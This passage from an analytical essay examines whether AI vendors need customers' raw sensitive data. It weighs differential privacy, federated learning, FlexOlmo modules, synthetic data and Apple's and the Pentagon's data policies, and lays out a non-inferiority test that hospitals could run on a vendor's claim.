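|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing the right ending (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Everyday social situations (SIQA) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not given |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

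The VaultGemma team concluded that today's private training produces models about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. VaultGemma used the data and recipe of the older Gemma 2, so some of its gap to Gemma 3 may be unrelated to privacy.

The loss was worst on trivia, where VaultGemma scored less than a third of what Gemma 3 did. Many trivia answers appear in only a few documents, and the method is designed to limit how much the model learns from any one document. VaultGemma was also less accurate than Gemma 3 in free writing. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), 39.5 percent of the facts in VaultGemma's average answer on science topics were correct, compared with 50.4 percent for Gemma 3 and 39.1 percent for GPT-2.

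A vendor that wants customer records for the rare events in them can fairly object that differential privacy would suppress much of what it is looking for. The objection weakens as the number of cases grows, because a fraud pattern that appears in 5,000 records is much easier to learn with differential privacy than one that appears in five.

The team tested VaultGemma for memorisation by prompting it with the first 50 tokens of each of about a million training samples and checking whether it continued with the next 50. They detected none, but found some in every ordinary Gemma model they compared.

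The formal guarantee is narrower than the ε suggests because it covers only one stretch of 1,024 tokens at a time. A document could also appear in the mixture up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy separately. If one patient's notes filled ten such stretches, the standard rule for groups of records would raise her ε to as much as 20, which would allow her notes to change the probability of a given training result by a factor of about 485 million. A customer should therefore ask for an ε per patient or per client, not per piece of text.

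VaultGemma also isn't an example of training without a handover, since Google held all the text. Differential privacy protects people from those who use the model, and it takes federated learning or a private copy to keep their records from the company that trains it. (Companies can combine noise with data that stays on people's devices, as Apple does to learn about usage.)

The team warns that adding noise only during fine-tuning creates a false sense of security, because the model may already have memorised private text from its original training. That is true of the web text, but a hospital's notes would enter only at the fine-tuning stage, so noise added then protects them. This approach also sacrifices less performance. Xuechen Li and colleagues at Stanford found in 2021 that starting from a large pretrained model recovered much of the performance that private training usually loses.

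### Alone, together and pooled

Federated learning loses much less accuracy when no noise is added. To judge it, a customer needs to know how well a model performs when trained at each site alone, across the sites together, and on all the records in one place.

*Federated Learning used for predicting outcomes in SARS-COV-2 patients* (Flores, Dayan and colleagues, 2021) first described EXAM, a well-known early trial in which 20 institutions in several countries trained a model on about 16,000 cases. The model used chest X-rays, vital signs and laboratory results to predict how much oxygen a COVID-19 patient would need. In the version that *Nature Medicine* published later that year, the shared model's average score was 16 percent higher than that of the models the sites had trained alone, and 38 percent higher on patients from other sites. The headline results don't include a model trained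 on pooled records, so they show that collaborating worked better than training alone but not whether pooling the records would have worked better still.

Other studies report the third number. *Federated learning with hyper-network* (2023) tested models that classify microscope slides of lung cancer from three sites. *Federated Learning for Predicting Major Postoperative Complications* (2025) covered surgical patients at University of Florida hospitals in Gainesville and Jacksonville. *Federated Learning-Based Model for Predicting Mortality*, a 2025 meta-analysis, combined results from studies of models that predict deaths. All the scores below are AUROCs.

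| Task | One site alone | Federated | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer slides | 0.881 to 0.895 | 0.912 | 0.932 |
| Long stay in intensive care, Gainesville patients | 0.90 (0.79 with Jacksonville's model) | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Long stay in intensive care, Jacksonville patients | 0.89 (0.82 with Gainesville's model) | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Deaths, across several studies | not given | 0.81 | 0.82 |

On the lung slides, federated averaging closed a little over half of the gap between training alone and pooling the data, and a more elaborate federated method reached 0.920. But scores varied by about 0.03 between runs, so these differences could partly be noise. In the meta-analysis, the gap between federated and pooled training was 0.01, with heavily overlapping margins of error. None of its studies reported calibration, meaning whether about 20 percent of patients given a 20 percent risk of dying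 actually die. Doctors would need to know this before relying on the predicted risks.

Gaps this small make premise 4 hard to defend for medical prediction. A European vendor that argued the difference matters would still have to pass the GDPR's balancing step with a gain of one hundredth.

Google has tested this on a much larger scale with its phone keyboard. In 2018, Hard and colleagues described using federated learning to train a next-word predictor across users' phones, since a single phone holds too little text. They compared it with the same model trained on Google's servers with text snippets from people who had agreed to share them. The federated version predicted slightly better, because the text on people's phones represents their typing better than the snippets do. In 2023, Google reported that all of the keyboard's neural next-word models had differential privacy guarantees.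 These models are small and built only to suggest the next word on a keyboard, so the result may not hold for a chatbot.

Results for medical text are similar but more mixed. In 2024 Le Peng and colleagues at the University of Minnesota trained language models to extract information from eight collections of biomedical text. The federated models consistently beat those trained on one participant's data, and sometimes matched models trained on all the data combined. They did worse when the researchers divided the same amount of text among more participants. They also beat large general models given at most one worked example, although general models have improved a great deal since.

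### FlexOlmo

Federated averaging requires everyone to train at the same time and agree on one model. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), tries a looser arrangement. It uses a mixture-of-experts model, which contains several parallel modules and a router that picks the modules for each piece of text.

Ai2 first trains a model on public data and publishes it. A data owner adds a second module, which starts as a copy of the public one, and trains it on their own data while everything else stays frozen. Because every owner trains against the same frozen model, the modules work together later without being trained together. The owner then contributes the module and a short numerical summary of the data, which the router uses to determine when to activate the module. If the owner withdraws, the operator deletes the module, which also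 removes the data's influence. With federated averaging, C's contribution is permanently mixed into the 0.58.

The researchers used seven "closed" datasets and 31 tests. The combined model scored 41 percent higher on average than the public model alone and 10.1 percent higher than separately trained models merged in other ways. It also outperformed an ordinary mixture-of-experts model trained on all the data with the same amount of computing. Continuing to train the public model on the closed data improved its performance on some tasks but worsened it on others.

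The pooled comparison is the most relevant to premise 4, and FlexOlmo did better in it. But the closed datasets were stand-ins, such as news articles, Reddit posts, computer code and academic papers, so the study does not show that a bank's complaint files or a hospital's notes would combine as well. A module can also memorise its training data, so contributing one could still expose some of the owner's records. Owners can train their modules with differential privacy, but the VaultGemma results suggest that the loss of quality may be large.

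### Uneven data, cost and debugging

Vendors have three practical objections besides weaker results, and all of them have some force.

Hospitals differ in their patients, equipment and habits, and averaging can lose what is specific to each. In the worked example, hospital C's patients pulled the parameter to 1.00, but the shared model ended up at 0.58. The same thing happened in Florida, despite a method designed to correct for differences between sites. The federated model scored 0.87 on Jacksonville's patients, while Jacksonville's own model scored 0.89. But the researchers' pooled model did no better than Jacksonville's own, so handing over its data would not have helped the hospital on this task.

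Uneven data can also be the reason to collaborate. In *Explainable, federated deep learning model predicts disease progression risk* (2025), three German hospitals trained a model on images of skin cancer. The AUROC rose by 63 percent at Munich and fell by at most 2 percent at Cologne and Bonn. Since an AUROC can't exceed 1, Munich must have started at 0.61 or lower, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The obvious remedy for the losses is to let each hospital fine-tune the shared model on its own patients' data.

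Cost is a stronger objection for large models. Shi and colleagues attribute the limited use of federated learning in language models to the high cost of synchronised training and to weaker performance. A model with 7 billion parameters is about 14 gigabytes, so 20 hospitals exchanging it in both directions for 100 rounds would move 56 terabytes. Developers can reduce this by freezing the model and training a small add-on called an adapter. With an adapter of 20 million parameters, the total falls to an easily manageable 160 gigabytes. Each hospital still needs suitable processors and someone to run them, which is a reason for higher prices but doesn't prove that the hospitals must hand over their data.

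Debugging may be the hardest objection to answer. If one hospital recorded weight in pounds and the others in kilograms, the vendor would notice that the model had got worse but have no records to inspect. With secure aggregation, the vendor also couldn't tell which hospital sent the odd update. In 2019 Augenstein and colleagues at Google trained a separate generative model across devices, with differential privacy, and used its artificial examples to find a bug in how an app processed text. They had planted the bug themselves, so the test was easier than a real investigation.

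A vendor can also have the hospitals run its checks and return only counts, such as how many recorded weights exceed 200, or ask hospital staff, who are already allowed to see the records, to look at them. When that fails, an engineer can examine some records on the hospital's own machines under supervision. The objection therefore supports occasional access to a few records, but not exporting an archive.

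### Classified data

The US military, which has the most sensitive records of any customer here, plans to let companies train models on them. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* recounts a 2026 MIT Technology Review report based on a defence official's account. Training would take place in accredited data centres, where the department would combine its classified data with a copy of the company's model. The department would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with security clearance. Previously, models on classified systems could read secret documents when answering questions but could not be trained on them.

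According to an article published by AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, a model undergoing such training would first learn military vocabulary and document formats from unclassified material. It would train on curated classified libraries only after moving to a system with no internet connection. The official said the Pentagon would take a similar precaution by first testing the models with unclassified data such as commercial satellite images. That test could also provide the baseline, since there would be little reason to train on secret images if a model trained on commercial ones did the job.

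If the plan works, a vendor would struggle to explain why a customer's support tickets must leave its premises. But it is still a plan, with no published results, and few customers have the Pentagon's budget or data centres.

The department has also reversed the usual burden of proof. In a January memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, to open its data for AI. An office that refuses a data request from the department's AI chief must justify the refusal within seven days, whereas European law requires the party that wants the data to justify itself. The order covers AI use in general, so it isn't evidence that the department needs to train on the data rather than retrieve it.

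Even if sensitive data never leaves an organization, training a model on it can expose it to people inside who aren't allowed to see it. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* recounts a warning from Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, that a single model serving the whole department could reveal information to staff without the right clearance. Retrieval avoids this more easily, because the system can check a person's clearance before fetching a document. Differential privacy would not help much, since the same secret may appear in dozens of reports and the point of the training is for the model to learn it. A safer design would use a separate copy of the model for each level of clearance, or modules like FlexOlmo's that the system switches off for people who aren't allowed to see the underlying data.

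For everyday work, the department has chosen not to have models trained on its data. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in September, in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, that the military version of ChatGPT is for unclassified tasks and that OpenAI's models do not train on its data.

Hegseth also wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. Each time a better model appeared, the Pentagon would have to repeat its training on classified data to keep its private copy up to date. A library of documents for retrieval works with a new model immediately. The Pentagon would therefore need to show that training beats retrieval by enough to justify repeating it several times a year.

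## Synthetic data in place of real records

Training inside a hospital keeps the records in the building, but the model still learns from real patients' data. Synthetic data might remove real patients from the training set altogether. Premise 5 addresses whether it can do so without making the model noticeably worse. Under European law, companies are already expected to consider this question before they train on personal data.

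People use the term "synthetic data" for very different things. It can mean a clinical note that a chatbot writes from a one-line instruction, or a table of invented patients that software has modelled on a hospital's database. Only the table requires the hospital's records to produce.

### Written, fitted and simulated data

The simplest method is to have a general model write the data. A developer asks for a discharge summary for a 70-year-old with heart failure and failing kidneys, in the clipped style of a busy ward, and then for 100,000 more with different details. But the summaries contain only what the general model has already learned about patients and wards. Lin, Yu and Lee found in 2025 that commercial language models could produce believable medical records with a few variables, but the records lost their realistic distributions and correlations as the number of variables grew.

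A developer can instead fit a generator to real records. Suppose 12 percent of a hospital's patients have diabetes and 60 percent of those take metformin, a common diabetes drug. The developer trains the generator on the hospital's database until it has learned those proportions, along with thousands of less obvious ones, and then draws invented patients from it. About 7 in 100 of them will have diabetes and take metformin, a pattern the generator could only have learned from the database.

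Fitted synthetic data therefore reduces exposure without removing the need for real records. The reduction can still be valuable. If the hospital fits the generator on its own machines, the vendor receives only synthetic records and its engineers never see a real chart. But a vendor that wants to fit the generator itself is asking for the hospital's archive, so calling the data synthetic shouldn't reassure anyone.

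Some projects need summary statistics calculated from real records, but not the records themselves. In 2025, Barr and colleagues gave GPT-4o summary statistics from a public dataset of surgical patients and asked it to generate matching synthetic patients. The synthetic patients showed no statistically significant difference from the real ones on 12 of 13 variables.

The third method, simulation, generates data from rules that people have written down. Synthea, an open-source program, creates medical histories for imaginary patients from published health statistics and clinical guidelines. It can't produce anything its programmers left out. When researchers checked it against real quality-of-care figures in 2019, none of its patients with high blood pressure had it under control, compared with roughly 70 percent of real American patients, because its rules barely covered how people fare after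 treatment. Simulation works much better where people know the rules, as with the physics of a robot arm or the arithmetic of an invoice.

### Training on synthetic records, testing on real ones

A synthetic dataset can match the real one variable by variable and still produce a poor model, because a model learns mostly from the relationships between variables. A more useful check is to train identical models on the synthetic and real sets, then score both on real records that neither has seen. Esteban, Hyland and Rätsch named this procedure "train on synthetic, test on real" in 2017 work on intensive-care data. The gap between the scores is the performance the developer loses by giving up the real records.

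Models trained on synthetic health records can perform almost as well as models trained on real ones. In 2023, Theodorou, Xiao and Sun built a generator called HALO and used its output to train models that identify patients' conditions. These models had an AUROC of 0.938, compared with 0.943 for models trained on real records. Models trained on both did slightly better than models trained on real records alone. But HALO was trained on real patient records, so the result supports having a hospital train a generator and share its output. It doesn't help a developer that has no access to records.

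The gap also depends on the generator. In 2025 Deng, Xu and colleagues presented TarDiff, which steers generation towards the records that would most improve a particular clinical prediction instead of the most typical ones. On six public datasets, models trained with its output scored up to 18.4 percent higher in AUROC than models trained with the output of rival generators. A vendor's poor results with one generator therefore show little about synthetic data in general. An old training recipe similarly made Epic's models seem to need far more data than they did.

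Also in 2025, Chen, Wu and colleagues compared several generators on the same hospital databases. Some neural generators did well on realism and usefulness, but simple rule-based methods protected privacy best. A vendor that reports the usefulness of one generator and the privacy of another would wrongly imply that a single generator achieved both.

A general model can sometimes write good training text from public sources. In a 2024 paper, Kweon and colleagues had GPT-3.5 turn published case reports into more than 150,000 notes in the style of hospital records. They trained one version of a clinical model, Asclepius, on those notes and another on real hospital notes. GPT-4 and medical professionals rated the two versions roughly equal at answering questions about real notes. This is close to the comparison that premise 5 requires. Its main weakness is that both versions learned from questions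 and answers written by a general model, so neither could get much better than that model at reading notes. A hospital's own clinicians might have written harder questions.

In 2024 Shanshan Wu and colleagues at Google prompted a large language model to produce text resembling what people type on their phones, then used that text to train the small next-word model in the company's phone keyboard. The keyboard model predicted real users' typing 19.0 to 22.8 percent more accurately, in relative terms, than the same model trained on standard public text. The synthetic text replaced the public text, but Google still went on to train the model on real typing, using federated learning on people's phones.

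Synthetic text seems better at teaching skills than facts. In 2024 Microsoft trained phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, on data that included a large share of synthetic text, much of it from GPT-4o. Phi-4 answered 56.1 percent of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, and GPT-4o answered 50.6 percent. On short questions about obscure facts, phi-4 got 3.0 percent right and GPT-4o got 39.4 percent, though phi-4's size and its training to admit ignorance account for part of that difference. Retrieval can supply facts such as a company's refund rules. Models have improved by training on artificial questions about German law, which is an encouraging sign that synthetic text could also teach skills such as reading the company's forms or following its tone.

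A comparison of real and synthetic training data can mislead if it leaves out the model's error rate before training on either. The speech app's recogniser got 30 percent of impaired users' words wrong, and 22 percent after training on volunteers' recordings. Suppose training on computer-generated imitations of impaired speech instead brought the error rate down to 24 percent. The vendor could correctly say that synthetic speech was 2 points worse, and the customer could correctly say that it delivered 6 of the 8 points of improvement that real recordings did. Readers need all three error rates to interpret either claim. If the synthetic version had scored 29 percent, the vendor would have a good case for real recordings, though it might still get them from volunteers.

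Vendors have a stronger case for needing real data when the model has to learn taste or behaviour. Zhuoyan Li and colleagues found in 2023 that classifiers trained on examples written by a language model fell further behind those trained on real examples as the task became more subjective. Detecting humour, for instance, is harder to teach this way than sorting news by topic. This fits what GitHub found with its next-edit feature, where the timing of programmers' real edits mattered but nobody had recorded it.

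They can also correctly point out that all these studies needed real records for the test, and a vendor can't certify synthetic data by testing it on more synthetic data. But a test needs far fewer records than training does, and the customer can run it on its own machines and return only the scores.

Contracts can also be an obstacle. Some companies that sell access to general models forbid customers from using the output to build competing models, so a small vendor may have to use an open model that writes worse data. That makes synthetic data more expensive or less effective, and the vendor should say so.

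### What fitted data can reveal

Synthetic data can reveal whose records were used to generate it. Suppose a hospital's database contains a single 34-year-old man with a rare metabolic disorder and three hip operations. If the synthetic version includes a 35-year-old man with the same disorder and three hip operations, anyone who knows the real man can be fairly sure that the generator was trained on his record. Working out whether a person's record was in the training data is called a membership inference attack. If the database covers patients at an HIV clinic, knowing that someone's record was included is enough to reveal their diagnosis.

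People with unusual records face most of this risk. In a 2022 study, Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso attacked several generators fitted to hospital discharge records and census data. Many outliers remained exposed, and the researchers couldn't predict which ones a generator would protect. The synthetic data that protected people well had also lost much of its usefulness.

Many sellers of synthetic data use a similarity score to reassure customers that no invented record is too close to a real one. In 2025 Yao, Krčo and colleagues showed that datasets could pass this kind of check and still be highly vulnerable to membership inference. The same year, Ganev and De Cristofaro reconstructed at least 78 percent of the outliers in the original data, using access to a fitted generator and its privacy scores. They used the scores to see how close each guess was to a real record, and kept guessing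 until they matched one. A hospital should therefore ask a seller for the results of an actual attack, especially on its most unusual patients.

Synthetic text also leaks private data, but in a slightly different pattern. Meeus and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on private text, had the models write new text, and did clearly better than chance at inferring the private text from the new text alone. Planting strange strings in the private text is a standard way to check for leaks, but it was a poor test here because a model writing ordinary sentences rarely reproduces strange ones. An auditor who relied on planted strings would underestimate the risk to ordinary-looking sentences.

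Fitting the generator with differential privacy protects the people in the real records, however much data the generator produces. But it also makes the generator less accurate about whatever appears in only a few records, as with VaultGemma's trivia scores. This is a problem when the purpose is to detect something rare, such as an unusual fraud, because synthetic records that reproduce the fraud faithfully may expose its few victims, and protecting the victims may remove the fraud from the data. Records written by a general model that hasn't seen the real ones expose no customers, but they can only describe frauds covered in that model's training data. For rare events, a vendor's objection to synthetic data is therefore often correct, and it is usually better to train the model where the real records are held.

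### Model collapse

Vendors sometimes argue that a model trained on other models' output will deteriorate. The research behind this claim is sound, but it covers a particular procedure. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, trained the next model on its output, and repeated the process. The text got worse with each generation. By the ninth, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails.

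The rare material goes first, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose a dialect appears in 1 of 10,000 call transcripts, and each generation of a model perfectly reproduces the proportions in its training data. Each new dataset has 10,000 transcripts. The chance that the dialect is missing from the next dataset is

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 37%.

Rare cases can disappear when each model is trained only on synthetic data from the previous one. Suppose a type of case appears once in the real records, and each model reproduces the frequencies in its training data exactly, then generates a random sample of the same size to train the next model. The chance that the case is missing after five generations is about 73 percent, because any sample can omit it by chance and later models cannot recover it. Real models also favour typical output, which speeds up the loss.

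In 2024 Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked what happens if developers add each new batch of synthetic data to the old data instead of replacing it. For linear regression they could work out the answer exactly. Let e be the first model's excess error, meaning the error that comes from having limited data. If every generation trains only on the previous one's output, the excess error after n generations is

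n · e.

If every generation trains on the original real data plus all the synthetic batches so far, the excess error is at most

e · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

which never exceeds about 1.64e. The terms shrink because the newest batch makes up only 1/n of the pool after n generations, so its noise moves the model 1/n as far and adds 1/n² as much squared error. After ten generations, replacing the data gives ten times the original excess error and keeping it gives at most 1.55 times. The team saw the same difference in experiments with language models and with models that generate molecules and images.

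Keeping the real data does not fully prevent model collapse. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues warned in a paper presented in 2025 that if the synthetic data differs systematically from the real data, even a small fixed share of it can limit how much the model improves as the dataset grows. Feng's group also found that even an imperfect checker that discards bad output can prevent collapse. This may be one reason synthetic data has worked well for code and mathematics, where a computer can run the program or check the answer.

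A vendor that trains once on notes from a general model isn't running the procedure in the *Nature* paper, so the paper's results don't justify demanding a customer's files. A vendor planning many generations does need to keep real data in its training set, but that data could be public or come from records the vendor already holds lawfully. It needs to keep collecting real data only if the world changes, since old text doesn't include next year's slang or scams.

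### Apple's synthetic emails

Apple provides the best-documented case of a company that tried synthetic data first and then asked for the real thing. Its starting problem was email. It wanted its models to write better summaries of people's messages, and it had promised not to collect the messages. In April 2025 Apple explained how it meant to do this with help from users who had agreed to share Device Analytics, its general reports on how people use their devices:

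1. A language model writes a large set of emails on many topics, without any knowledge of users' mail. One might ask whether the reader would like to play tennis tomorrow at 11:30.
2. Apple converts each email into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents features such as its language, topic and length, and sends the embeddings to a small number of participating devices.
3. Each device takes a small sample of its owner's recent emails, converts them in the same way and works out which synthetic email is closest.
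4. The device sends Apple a noisy signal of its choice. Apple adds up the signals from all the devices to see which synthetic emails they chose most often.
5. Apple uses the winners for training or testing, or writes variations on them, such as soccer instead of tennis, and repeats the process.

The noise in step 4 can be surprisingly heavy without spoiling the count. Suppose 20,000 devices choose among 100 synthetic emails, and each device reports its true choice half the time and a random email the other half. If the tennis email is the true choice of 1,000 devices, it gets about 500 honest reports and 100 random ones. An email that no device chose also gets about 100 random reports. Apple subtracts 100 from the tennis email's 600, doubles the result, and is back at 1,000. One person's choice is lost in the random variation, which is around ten reports either way. (These numbers are invented.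 Apple didn't publish its own.)

This design falls between written and fitted data. A general model writes the emails, but real messages determine which ones are kept, so the method needs access to real mail. That access happens on the owner's device, and Apple receives nothing from the messages except the noisy vote. The design therefore counts against premise 4 as much as premise 5.

The method also misses anything unusual. Apple uses a related technique to find popular requests for Genmoji, its custom emoji, and sets the noise so that it can detect a term only when hundreds of people use it. That threshold is what makes the technique private. The email method likewise won't pick up a style of email that only a few dozen people write.

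Apple did not report how much the selected emails improved its summaries, or whether they worked better than emails chosen at random. The method is a credible alternative to collecting mail, but Apple's post doesn't show how well it works.

Some press coverage presented the post as a claim that real user data is necessary. PYMNTS's *Apple to Tap User Data for LLM Training* reported that Apple had found synthetic data ineffective. Apple had written that its way of spotting trends in short Genmoji requests was ineffective for whole emails, and synthetic emails were its solution to that problem. MacRumors' *Here's How Apple is Working to Improve Apple Intelligence* described the method accurately but said in its introduction that Apple needs user data to improve its writing and summary tools, although an aggregate vote about synthetic emails is user data only in a very limited sense.

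### Apple asks for Siri recordings

Apple had collected some people's speech for years, with their permission. Apple (2025) said in January of that year that it kept recordings of requests to Siri, its voice assistant, only from users who had opted in to help improve Siri, and that it used them "solely for that purpose". Apple's *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy* lists not only Siri but also Search, Voice Control, Translate and speech recognition among the systems that Apple may fine-tune on transcripts. Apple may keep the data for two years, and longer for the small part that its staff review. Reviewers may also see related details, such as the names of a user's contacts.

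Apple (2026) repeated in a January summary of its training data that the foundation models, the large general models behind Apple Intelligence, were off limits. The summary described synthetic text, images and audio as a supplement to real-world data. So Apple was already using synthetic data widely and never claimed that it could replace every kind of real data.

Apple said that it had trained its new on-device model without recordings of users, though such recordings would presumably be most valuable for features like dictation and spoken voice. In June 2026 it reported improvements in both. Graders preferred the new model's dictation in 44.7 percent of comparisons and the previous system's in 17.6 percent. The new model's spoken voice scored 4.15 out of 5, up from 3.87.

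At the end of August, Apple added an exception to the promise for people who explicitly choose to help. iOS 27, released on 14 September, asks users to let Apple collect their text and audio interactions to "help improve foundation models and Siri" (Miller, 2026, *iOS 27 adds new opt-in setting for sharing data*). The setup screen offers two answers, "Share Audio and Text" and "Not Now".

| | Earlier setting | iOS 27 setting |
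|---|---|---|
| Data shared | Audio and transcripts from Siri, Dictation and Translate | The same |
| Models that Apple may improve with it | Siri, Dictation, speech recognition and a few other language features | These, plus the foundation models |
| Link to the person | A random identifier that changes several times an hour | Not linked to the Apple Account, with steps to remove personal details |
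| Choice | Off unless the user agrees | Off unless the user agrees |

The wider purpose is a substantial change for users. Someone who let Apple use a recording in 2024 to check why Siri misheard a street name might not want the same recording to help train a model that writes emails for everyone.

Furno (2026) reports in *Apple ouvre discrètement la porte à l’entraînement de ses IA* that Apple's American privacy page included the exception on 14 September, while the French page still gave the old promise. MacTechNews noticed that the button for agreeing is blue and prominent, that the one for declining is grey, and that "not now" suggests Apple will ask again. It also credited Apple with asking openly, when many AI companies put the equivalent in small print. The design affects consent, and it may also give Apple a large and fairly representative group of volunteers, which would weaken any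 rival's argument that volunteers are too few or too unusual to learn from.

### Did the reversal prove that Apple needed the data?

AppleInsider's *Apple has altered course on using customer data to train its AI* (2026) concluded that Apple "realistically needs customer data" to make the new Siri work well. The claim has some merit. Apple had made its refusal to train on users' data a selling point, and it must have known that reversing this policy would bring bad headlines. A company doesn't usually accept bad publicity without expecting a gain.

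The reversal doesn't show how large the gain was or what Apple compared it with. Its request to users contains no measurement, and neither the April 2025 post nor the June 2026 results include an ablation. Someone could read the June results as evidence for the opposite conclusion, because dictation had improved so much without users' recordings.

Apple also did not give up on synthetic emails. The new permission covers what people say and type to Siri, Dictation and Translate, not their email. MacTechNews quotes a document that Apple published on 9 September, after the promise had changed. It still describes gathering aggregate trends from participating devices to improve Apple Intelligence. Apple would presumably have asked for real emails if the synthetic ones had failed.

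Apple may also have had a more mundane reason. The new Siri runs on the foundation models, so improving Siri and training the foundation models had become nearly the same activity. Apple already held recordings from people who wanted to help with Siri, but its old promise kept it from using them for the new Siri. In that case, Apple dropped a distinction that no longer suited its product, without having found synthetic data inadequate. Apple has published nothing that settles which explanation is right, and both may be partly true.

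Apple could test this by training three versions of a speech model: one on public, licensed and synthetic speech, a second that adds recordings from paid participants in its dedicated studies, and a third that also adds the opted-in Siri requests. It could then compare all three on opted-in requests held out of training, with separate results for each language and for people with unusual accents. If the third version did much better than the second, Apple would have good evidence for premise 5, at least for speech. If the second came close, the Siri requests would be a convenience that saves Apple the cost of paying people to talk.

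## How a customer or regulator can test the claim

Apple could run that three-way comparison itself because it has the models, the recordings and the engineers. A hospital or privacy regulator told that a model needs sensitive data usually has only the vendor's word. It can still get a good answer from a test if both sides agree on the rules before anyone trains a model.

An invented example shows how this might work. A vendor has sold a group of four hospitals a tool that reads the notes doctors write when patients go home. The tool lists any follow-up a patient still needs, such as a scan or a blood test. The vendor says that the tool makes too many mistakes, and that to fix it the company needs a copy of the group's archive of 600,000 discharge notes. The two sides agree on a plan:

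1. Fix the purpose and the way of scoring.
2. Choose the baseline.
3. Set the largest loss of accuracy the hospitals would accept.
4. Calculate how many test notes that requires.
5. Build each alternative with equal effort.
6. Score every version on later notes that none of them has seen.
7. Report small groups of patients separately.

### Purpose, score and baseline

"Improving the product" is too vague to score, so the two sides choose a narrower purpose, such as listing every outstanding follow-up in a note and nothing else. Two doctors write the correct list for each test note without seeing the tool's output, and the tool's list counts as correct only if it matches theirs. Where a missed case is much worse than a false alarm, testers should score the two errors separately, as *Efficient Noninferiority Testing Procedures for Simultaneously Assessing Sensitivity and Specificity* does for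 medical tests.

They also keep the scoring software fixed, because small choices in it can affect the score more than the training data does. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, changed only the rule for extracting the final answer from a model's text, and the model's score on a set of maths problems rose from 23.2 to 56.6 percent.

The baseline is the best general model that the hospitals can run on their own network. The vendor had wanted to use the model in its own tool, which is older.

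### The margin

The two sides need to agree on the non-inferiority margin, which is how much worse an alternative to handing over the archive can be and still count as good enough. The hospitals choose 2 percentage points, or two more faulty lists in every hundred notes.

*Superiority and non-inferiority*, a paper on clinical trials, recommends setting the margin at the smallest difference that expert clinicians and patients consider important. The benefits of the alternative can justify a wider margin. *artbin* (Marley-Zagar, White and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial whose designers accepted a 10-point margin for a shorter treatment for drug-resistant tuberculosis because the standard treatment took so long. The shorter treatment was about 1 percent less effective and passed.

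Anyone who picks the margin after seeing the results can make almost any alternative pass or fail. Setting it early is easy. *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models (2026)*, a plan for comparing models across languages, sets a 2-point margin before the main experiment. But few developers do this. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed language model (a smaller, cheaper copy) was equivalent to the original, and found no margin stated in advance for any of them.

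A regulator that wants a usable test has to accept a small loss in performance, even though "just as effectively" in European law might seem to require a margin of zero. With a margin of zero, an alternative exactly as good as full access would pass only 5 percent of the time, however many notes the hospitals used.

### How many test notes

Let d be the alternative's accuracy minus the accuracy of the model with full access, and let Δ be the margin. The testers start by assuming that the alternative is unacceptably worse, meaning that d is −Δ or lower. They drop that assumption only if

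d̂ − 1.645 × SE > −Δ

where d̂ is the difference they measured and SE, the standard error, is how much d̂ would typically vary from one random set of notes to another. The number 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly passing a bad alternative to 5 percent.

This requirement is stricter than finding "no significant difference". If two models score 90 and 85 on 100 notes each, the difference is not statistically significant, but the second model could easily be 10 points worse.

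The testers also want a good alternative to have a decent chance of passing, usually 80 percent, which is the test's power. If both models have an accuracy of p and each is scored on its own set of notes, each set needs

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2p(1 − p) / Δ²

notes. At 90 percent accuracy and a 2-point margin, that is 6.18 × 0.18 / 0.0004, or about 2,800 notes for each model. (Marley-Zagar and colleagues' software, which uses a slightly different test, gives 457 per group at a 5-point margin, where this formula gives 446.)

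The test usually needs fewer notes if both models are scored on the same ones. The formula becomes n = 6.18 × q / Δ², where q is the share of notes on which exactly one model is right. If the models' mistakes were unrelated, q would be 0.18 and each model would still have to be scored on 2,800 notes, though the same 2,800 could be used for both. Models tend to get the same difficult notes wrong, so q is usually lower.

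| Margin | Separate notes for each model | The same notes for both, if q is 9% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 446 each | 223 |
| 2 points | 2,783 each | 1,392 |
| 1 point | 11,129 each | 5,565 |

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation (2026)* expresses the saving as a factor of 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two models' results. In the table ρ is 0.5, so the number halves. Singh compared compressed models with their originals and found that pairing cut the number of test questions by a factor of 2.3 to 14.7, depending on the benchmark. But those models were near-copies of each other, so the hospitals shouldn't expect to save that much. (Singh presents his sample sizes as enough for a two-sided test of equivalence, which would really need nearly 40 percent more questions. They are right for the one-sided test here.)

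These numbers can be too small for two reasons. If the alternative is truly 1 point worse, it is only 1 point inside the margin, and the test needs four times as many notes. Several notes from one patient also don't count as several independent cases, and *Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) shows that treating them as independent makes results look more certain than they are.

The hospitals take one note per patient. They guess that q will be about 10 percent, which requires 1,546 notes, and collect 2,000 to be safe.

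### Building the versions

The hospitals set up seven versions of the tool. The first is the general model alone. The second adds retrieval, which gives the model the hospitals' abbreviations, note templates and follow-up rules. The other five use the same retrieval and add training on different data:

- public and licensed notes
- synthetic notes written by a general model
- a random sample of 20,000 of the hospitals' notes
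- all 600,000 notes, with federated training
- all 600,000 notes pooled in one place, which is what the vendor asked for

The pooled training runs in the hospital group's own data centre, so the vendor can show how well its preferred model would perform before any notes leave the site.

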